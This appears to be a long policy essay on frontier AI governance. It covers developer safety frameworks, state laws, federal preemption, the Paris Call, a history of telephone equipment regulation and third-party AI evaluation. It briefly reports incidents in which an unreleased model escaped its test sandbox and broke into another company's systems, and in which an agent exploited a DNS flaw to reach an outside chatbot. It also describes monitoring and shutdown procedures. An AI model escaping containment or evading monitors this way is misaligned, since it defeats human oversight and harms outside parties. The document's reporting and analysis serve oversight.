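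A company doesn't break a promise by using an exit clause written into it. But officials and the public were relying on the promise, and some of them had treated it as a reason to delay legislation.

Anthropic's replacement has some advantages. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out procedures for publishing risk reports, choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. A company that reports its risks honestly while continuing to develop AI may inform the public better than one that promises to stop and then avoids finding evidence that would require it to. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on how its commitments relate to competitors.

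All three developers now make some of their commitments depend on what others do, so their own policies allow the kind of relaxation that Judge Leventhal feared in the car case. This protects them from losing ground to a careless competitor, but it also lets one such competitor weaken several frameworks at once. A law that bound everyone would remove this excuse for relaxing commitments, which is one of the better arguments for turning frameworks into law.

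### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can restrain a company. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused part of its newest model's training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

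Under the new procedure described by Fortune (2026), automated monitors would alert OpenAI's staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were to pause the training run immediately.

The second pause came a month later. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that on September 20 an AI agent doing a training task that involved searching for information found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses. The agent used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. If the August procedure was already in force, OpenAI seems to have missed its own deadline by a wide margin. The company then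 stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two more barriers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the rules that followed. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't trust its training methods to make a new model behave. A central control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researchers who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it.

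In September OpenAI also began to describe safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use similar documents. Under a threshold system, work continues unless a test finds a danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue convincingly that work should continue. This matters when tests are unreliable, because a threshold system lets work continue if a weak test misses a danger, but a weak argument for safety should be rejected.

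OpenAI hasn't reached that standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues this kind of training, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI would also judge its own arguments, although the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July incident.

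The same limit applies to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which on September 1 announced the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold, for its hacking ability. OpenAI found and disclosed the danger and required stronger safeguards, but it also decided which safeguards would be enough.

These measures slowed OpenAI down and changed how it works, so they are better evidence for the framework than a promise would be. But OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, and the first pause came after its model had already broken into another company's systems.

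### When a company's promise becomes the legal standard

Critics of the state laws can object that requiring a developer to follow its own framework lets it write the law that applies to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the arrangement more favourably. In its account, the law relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

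The report's list of contributors shows that AI policy, government and industry draw on some of the same people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write the California working group's report, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor works at the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI. This fits a prediction by one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed that industry would want to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote a bad rule to please a future employer.

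The reply to the critics is that the state can now punish a company for breaking its promises, which used to bring only embarrassment. Brookings calls SB 53 an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into public accountability that officials can monitor and enforce. The law is also easier on new companies than a single standard copied from Anthropic or OpenAI, because each developer writes its own framework, so it is a poor example of raising rivals' costs.

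An early dispute suggests that enforcement could be hard. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model that it rated High for hacking ability, and the group said the company hadn't applied all the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group could allege a violation only because the law required OpenAI to follow its framework, but OpenAI's defence relied on wording the company had written itself.

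If the law sets no minimum standard, enforcement may also encourage companies to promise less, because specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. A developer that commits to ten specific safeguards breaks its framework if it misses any of them, while prosecutors will struggle to show that a developer that promised only "appropriate measures" has broken anything.

Companies have started to separate what they do voluntarily from what the law can enforce. Anthropic published a compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025, apart from its main safety policy. Because these documents are separate, it matters less than one might expect that the law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document for California and the EU in May 2026, and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond the legal requirements.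 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. The July incident involved an unreleased model in an internal test, which is at best a borderline case under that framework.

There are good reasons to keep voluntary and legally binding commitments in separate documents. A company may be willing to try ambitious safeguards only if a failed experiment isn't a violation. But the legally binding commitments are then narrower than the ones that made the companies look responsible.

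### The fight over federal preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have been a form of preemption, a federal limit on state rules. That December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

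In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in the House. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

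The case for preemption is that different rules in each state cost companies money and cause confusion. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced these state rules.

The patchwork is less of a problem for these three laws because they are so similar. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that all three let developers meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. If Congress passed an equally strong law, much of the duplication would disappear without preemption. Preemption matters most where the federal rule is weaker than the state one or doesn't exist.

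A three-year ban is better than a permanent one because Congress would have to decide again, as the European Commission did with its car exemption. But California took less than fourteen months to go from signing a disclosure law to proposing a power to shut AI systems down, so a three-year ban would be long enough to miss two such sequences.

The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. In October 2026, the White House and some of the leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono welcomes it as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but notes that it leaves questions open. If Congress blocked state laws and left this document in their place, a voluntary promise would replace binding rules.

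Some of the developers say they want more than that. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require safety and security measures, starting with safeguards on which there is consensus and strengthening them as capabilities grow. This is the same sequencing argument, made by another incumbent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus, which centres on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The consensus therefore covers practices the leading companies had already adopted.

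### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed another voluntary pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. Cohere's chief executive had warned two months earlier about a cartel of American developers. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

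The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. After the July incident, the shutdown promise is more useful than it would have seemed in 2024. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing practices, so a company could keep this promise without changing anything.

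In some ways the pledge is weaker than the one in Seoul. It sets no deadline, though even the European carmakers' 1998 promise had one. The companies also don't promise to stop if they can't control a risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked teeth.

But the Paris text also commits its signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. In Seoul the companies had promised to follow their own thresholds. The companies will have nothing to comply with unless governments write the standards, but if governments do, the pledge will make it awkward for the signatories to oppose them.

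### How far control has moved

Voluntary frameworks and the laws built on them have not visibly changed who builds the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led before the laws, and they still lead. Their models have changed only slightly. OpenAI isolates and monitors its models more strictly, but the frameworks did not require developers to build a different kind of model.

Governments have so far taken over only part of the control that developers had over safety rules. Before 2025, a developer could abandon its framework without telling anyone. Now California can require developers to provide their frameworks, explain major changes and report serious incidents, and it can sue over violations. The European Commission can also reject a framework as inadequate. In the United States, developers still make the most important decision, which is how dangerous a model must be before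 they have to address the danger.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues expect more laws to follow SB 53 and say that they should. They describe SB 53's purpose as producing evidence for those later laws. They also warn that California's first choices about how to apply it will shape the state's approach for years, which is how lock-in would begin.

Newsom's next move is the best evidence yet for their optimism. On November 18, 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and an emergency power for the state to shut AI systems down. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that he wants to show the country what responsible leadership looks like. A disclosure law may not be what changed his mind, since the incidents of 2026 alarmed many people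 who had never read a safety framework. His term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether any of his proposals become law.

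## Telephone equipment: a safety rule run by the incumbent, then by a regulator

For much of the twentieth century, the Bell System rented telephones to its American customers and decided whether they could attach anyone else's equipment to its lines. The system consisted of AT&T, the local telephone companies it controlled, and Western Electric, which made their equipment. Its power over telephones was similar to the power AI developers still have over their own safety thresholds.

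Bell said it needed this control to protect the network, and the danger was partly real. From 1969, Bell managed it by requiring its competitors' customers to rent a device. From 1977, a federal regulator managed it through published limits. The danger was the same in both periods, so the case is a useful test of how much depends on who controls approval.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

In 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust suit, and some members of Congress wanted to nationalise the telephone network. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, settled the suit with a letter to the Justice Department. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors.

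People still disagree about whether this settlement restrained the monopoly or strengthened it. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* connects it with the American promise of basic telephone service for everyone. Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai*, calls it a cautionary tale about regulatory capture. Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* argues that the emphasis on interconnection cemented AT&T's control. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* says the company gave up very little. According to Cybertelecom (2017), the damage was already done by 1913, when many independents were failing and would have preferred to sell to AT&T.

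The promise to connect covered long-distance lines but not Bell's local networks, so an independent company's customers might still be unable to call a Bell customer across the street. AT&T also kept growing. From 1914 to 1917 it bought about 221,000 telephones, with the lines that served them, and sold about 43,000, according to figures published by the website History of Computer Communications. The Mackinac Center describes a pledge by AT&T to sell as many lines as it acquired, but the company didn't reach that balance until 1918.

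In 1921 Congress ended the commitment and let telephone companies merge with regulators' permission. Federal regulators then approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions they considered up to 1934. The commitment may have slowed AT&T for a few years, but it also removed the threat of a breakup. The 1921 law was much more favorable to the company.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

AT&T's tariff, the terms and prices it filed with its regulator, barred customers from attaching anything that the telephone company hadn't supplied and allowed the company to cut off anyone who did. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that in the 1940s and 1950s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, eagerly accepted AT&T's "tenuous arguments" about harm.

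The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T against it, but in 1956 the D.C. Circuit ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC then told AT&T to stop banning harmless devices. AT&T filed a new tariff in 1957 that still banned devices for connecting its network to other communication systems, and the FCC let it take effect.

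The Carterfone was one of these devices. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, mostly for use with two-way radios. The radio operator put an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. This let a rancher or an oil worker with a radio talk to someone on the telephone.

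AT&T argued that it couldn't be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it. It also warned that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968). Commissioner Nicholas Johnson wrote that AT&T could set reasonable standards and change them when the network improved, and that manufacturers would then have to keep up. The FCC struck down the whole ban on outside devices because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones.

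But the FCC invited the telephone companies to propose their own rules for protecting the network instead of writing a replacement itself, so the company that had lost the case wrote the interim measure.

### Bell's protective connecting device

AT&T's new tariff took effect on January 1, 1969. It let customers attach their own equipment, subject to three conditions:

- Any equipment wired directly to the line had to go through a "connecting arrangement", a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for.
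- The telephone company had to supply whatever dialled the call or sent other control signals. An ordinary telephone did this, so customers still couldn't replace the telephone itself.
- The customer's equipment had to keep its signals within stated limits, even though the protective device stood between it and the network.

Equipment that worked by sound or magnetic induction, as the Carterfone did, needed no protective device. The tariff also kept older exceptions for the armed forces, NASA, railways, pipelines and customers in remote or dangerous places. Bell had evidently found ways to accommodate some outside equipment.

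The Justice Department, the Defense Department and several manufacturers asked the FCC to reject or investigate at least part of the tariff. The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let the tariff take effect but said this was not approval. The commission first wanted to see how the rules worked and to hold informal conferences with engineers. Johnson dissented. He compared Bell to an electric company demanding a monopoly on toasters, and warned that reforms won in public are often lost when officials implement them in private.

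Eight months later the conferences hadn't begun. The FCC's *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969) explains that the staff had been looking for outside experts, because the commission had "limited in-house capabilities" for such technical questions. Johnson dissented again, arguing that regulatory delay favors an established company by giving it time to copy what its competitors have invented.

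### What the device protected against

The FCC turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a panel led by an engineer from the research organisation MITRE. The panel included executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories, and people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and other organisations that used or made equipment.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter of the panel's report, describes several ways a badly made device could do harm. The most serious was electric shock. Repair workers handled telephone wires with bare hands because the wires were too small and close together for gloves, and one cable could hold up to 2,700 pairs. A faulty device could send household current down one of those pairs. A device could also upset the electrical balance of a line, letting conversations leak between neighbouring wires.

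Control signals were another weak point. The network used a 2,600 hertz tone to manage long-distance calls, and a device that produced sound only around that pitch could disconnect a call or cause a billing error.

Finally, a device could send too strong a signal. People have little reason to shout into a telephone, but a company sending computer data gets fewer errors if it transmits more loudly, while everyone else gets more noise. The panel could say exactly how loud was too loud:

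1. Long-distance equipment carried many calls at once and worked best when the average channel carried about 0.025 milliwatts. Weaker signals got lost in background noise, and stronger ones interfered with each other.
2. Some channels were always idle, and usually only one person on a call spoke at a time. Each user could therefore send about twice the average, or 0.05 milliwatts.
3. A signal lost about a fifth of its power between the local exchange and the point where engineers measured it. The limit at the exchange was therefore about 0.063 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds.

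This was the same limit as in AT&T's tariff. The panel found that the tariff's limits had a sound technical basis, which is strong evidence against the view that Bell invented the danger to keep out competitors.

### What the panel concluded

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection of users' equipment would harm the network. It found two adequate ways to prevent this, which could be used alone or together. Bell could keep supplying its protective devices, or an authorised programme could set standards and certify equipment, installation and maintenance.

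The panel said that people with ordinary technical skills could understand and apply the limits. It also expected certification to give users more opportunities to innovate without significantly holding back the telephone companies. It left the choice to others because the decision depended on economics and industry structure.

By June 1970, a panel that included Bell executives had agreed that the network could be safe without Bell's device, yet the device remained compulsory for most directly connected equipment until 1977.

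### What the device cost competitors

Bell said it charged only enough to cover the cost of the devices, but only people who bought from a competitor had to pay. If Bell and a competitor each sold an answering machine for $100, and the competitor's required a device that rented for $2 a month, a customer would have paid $220 for the competitor's machine after five years, including rent. Unlike a fixed testing bill, this charge made every unit that competitors sold more expensive to use.

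Competitors also depended on Bell's timetable. AT&T told the FCC in 1968 that it would have equipment for unattended data terminals by mid-1969. The automatic version of its protective device for modems, which send computer data over telephone lines, arrived in mid-1970, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of protective device, each for particular equipment. Other companies began selling their own versions, which they said were cheaper and better.

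Some competitors gave up, including Litton, which left the telephone equipment business in about 1976, shortly before the rule changed (Conner, 1981, *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*). A jury found that AT&T had used the device requirement to suppress competition. In 1983 an appeals court upheld an award of about $277 million, which was three times Litton's losses, as antitrust law requires. Two years earlier, the same court had overturned most of another equipment seller's verdict against Bell companies, but ordered a new trial over the design of their protective device.

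State regulators mostly took Bell's side. They kept basic home service cheap partly by letting telephone companies charge more for business equipment and extension telephones, and competition threatened that revenue. In 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment and concluded that outside equipment had harmed telephone service. The FCC looked at the same data five weeks later and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

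That comparison weakens the claim that outside equipment was unusually troublesome. It doesn't prove that the protective devices were unnecessary, since many of the customers were using them.

### Registration under Part 68

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rules. It worked as follows:

1. The FCC published the electrical limits and testing procedures, which filled 112 pages. Any company could read them before designing a product.
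2. The manufacturer tested a model against the limits and applied to the FCC to register it. It registered each model once and didn't need approval for every telephone it sold.
3. Customers could connect most registered equipment through a standard plug and jack, without paying for a protective device.
4. Manufacturers that didn't want to register could still sell equipment for use with Bell's device.

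Bell had to register its new models too. The FCC worried that if only some companies had to register, the exempt companies could use the standards and complaint procedures against those that did. Most telephone company equipment already in use was exempt.

Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. The Fourth Circuit majority upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) and said the challengers were trying to preserve the telephone companies' "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. Bell first estimated that complying would cost it $350 million. After the FCC simplified the procedure and exempted older equipment, the estimate fell to $94 million for the first year. One independent manufacturer said redesigning its products could cost $500,000.

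Judge Emory Widener dissented because he thought ordinary customers would pay for the change. State regulators had estimated that competition could cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980, and the FCC hadn't tested that figure before acting. He also saw no reason to register Bell's equipment, which had been on the network for about a century.

The majority replied that removing the protective devices would make little difference to Bell's revenue, since Bell charged only what they cost. Widener argued more convincingly that sales of customer-owned telephones would rise once the requirement ended, because he saw little reason for people to buy their own telephones if they then had to rent another device from the telephone company. He meant this as an objection to registration, but it also explains well how the interim rule had protected Bell.

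### What happened afterwards

Later in 1977, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and registration went ahead. Shops began selling telephones and answering machines from many manufacturers, and customers could plug them straight into the wall. The Hayes Smartmodem of 1981 connected a personal computer directly to the telephone line and could dial calls itself, a function the 1969 tariff had reserved for Bell's equipment.

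Registration's effect on prices is harder to determine. Customers could now buy a telephone instead of renting one indefinitely, but electronics were also getting cheaper. Local service prices rose in the 1980s, as Widener had feared, but the 1984 breakup of AT&T also led to changes in the subsidy from long-distance calls, so registration was at most one cause.

The network kept working with millions of outside devices attached. The FCC also relaxed the system over time, which it would be unlikely to do if registered equipment had caused widespread damage. In 2000 the FCC proposed giving industry standards organisations responsibility for the technical criteria and considered letting suppliers declare that their own products complied.

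The FCC adopted a version of both ideas later that year. Accredited standards organisations now write the criteria, and the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, an industry body, publishes them and keeps a database of approved equipment. The council includes telephone companies, equipment manufacturers and testing laboratories. The FCC still defines what counts as harm, hears appeals and enforces the rules.

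AT&T didn't regain control when the industry took over the criteria. It had given up its local telephone companies in 1984 and its equipment factories in 1996, and the council had to represent companies with competing interests. The industry took over only after a public agency had opened the market. The planned AI standards body could reverse that order if today's leading developers controlled it from the start.

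### How far the comparison goes

Registration changed who made telephone equipment, what people could attach to the network, and who set the rules. The FCC still recognized the danger and kept electrical limits, but it took decisions about what could be attached away from the company that profited when competitors' products were hard to use.

The interim rule lasted eight years partly because it had no end date. Bell had no reason to hurry, and the FCC lacked the expertise to replace the rule quickly. The Academy's panel supplied much of that expertise in about a year, but the legal and political arguments took far longer.

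Bell had a reason to be too strict because it was judging its competitors' products. AI developers mostly judge their own models, which gives them a reason to be too lenient. If leading developers also wrote the tests for new companies, they could have a reason to be too strict with those companies as well. Making Bell meet the same published limits as everyone else dealt with both problems, but it depended on limits that an outsider could apply.

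Telephone equipment is much easier to test for safety than an AI model. An engineer can measure a telephone's signal in milliwatts, and a telephone that passes the test will usually behave the same way in a customer's home. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a model can behave differently when its instructions or tools change.

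## AI evaluations and who controls them

A telephone maker could register a new model with the FCC by showing that it met published electrical limits. Approving a frontier AI model involves at least five decisions, and different people can control each one:

1. Someone chooses the tests and decides which results count as dangerous. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen won't show whether the model hides its plans from its developer.
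2. Someone decides how much of the model the testers can reach. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending a model questions isn't enough. A tester who can also retrain it may bring out an ability that the developer trained it to hide.
3. Someone decides who sees the results, such as the developer's board, a government agency or other evaluators.
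4. Someone decides what the testers can publish, and when.
5. Someone decides whether the developer may release the model.

Controlling one step may be of little use without the others. Evaluators who can run any test but can't publish the results can't warn the public. An agency that can block a release but sees only the developer's own tests has to trust the developer about the danger.

The United States has three existing or planned arrangements for dividing these steps. Developers test their own models and invite outsiders to check them, the federal government tests some models before release, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an authority of their own.

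### Testing by invitation

Most outside testing has happened at a developer's request. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that the American and British government institutes had tested its o3 model before release, as had METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The testers had access to early versions and the one OpenAI meant to launch. METR, however, wrote that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent software, and that the model could probably do better with more effort.

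A model that fails a task when limited to a single answer may succeed when it can use tools and try many times. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. OpenAI now wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and what resources they used. Without these details, a developer could present a weak test as proof of safety.

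In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept such a delay because attackers could exploit an unrepaired flaw, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a company broke a promise.

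By then Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

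Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but few auditors would find it easy to stay strict with a client that might make them rich by buying their company.

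Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than an ordinary veto, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

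OpenAI still decides whether to release the model. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that a safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure, they required its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). That gives two state officials some influence over the release decision, although it would be hard for them to prove what a director had considered.

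Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

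OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to work more closely with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz is glad that the company chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but he fears that it is retreating from the promise. Both reactions seem fair. The assessors will see training data and monitoring records that a tester sending questions to o3 would not have seen, but OpenAI still chooses most of the people who can explain those records.

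### The dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks before it announced the programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

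Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

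OpenAI disputes this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It didn't publicly identify the information.

Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported more details, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

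A company with valuable secrets can reasonably forbid messages that it can't check later. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly because these conversations were awkward for it. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what that was.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case shows a weakness in testing by invitation, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look and the developer can fire those employees. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't give the same protection to those who tell METR. Giving evaluators a legal right to interview staff, and protecting the staff who answer, would address this weakness better than another promise of access.

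### Testing by the government

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until July 1. Such controls normally limit what companies sell or transfer abroad. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

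Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. If officials can take a model off the market after its release, a developer has a strong reason to get their agreement first, whatever the order calls the process.

A formal licence would usually come with published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Telephone makers could read Part 68 before designing anything, but an AI developer may not know what would satisfy the government until it has trained the model.

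Still, federal testing is the only one of the three arrangements in which someone outside a company has forced it to withdraw a model. METR could have published a damning report on the same models without keeping them off the market. The company was a leading incumbent, which counts against the idea that federal testing simply protects the leaders.

But officials can use the same discretion to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. Amodei's argument that the government should have to justify its decisions applies here. A requirement to give reasons would have helped Anthropic in June, and it would also help the public if officials approved a dangerous model after a private conversation.

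Government testers may not have enough people or computing power either. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute has led to concrete improvements in its systems. But some of the people planning the industry's own authority doubt that CAISI can keep up with the testing frontier models now need, according to a Chinese report on the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

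### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led body, modeled on the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, that would test frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

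Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed such a body before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

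The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on September 24 that the three companies would go ahead with an AI standards body without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with the other two on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

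The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would turn the companies' voluntary promises into working standards and decide who qualifies as an auditor. The planners haven't settled whether it would test models itself, how it would share the work with CAISI, or who could join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they haven't set out any enforcement powers.

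The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming its chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, advised the White House on AI until June. Others under discussion for senior posts include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, although the planners hadn't contacted everyone on the list.

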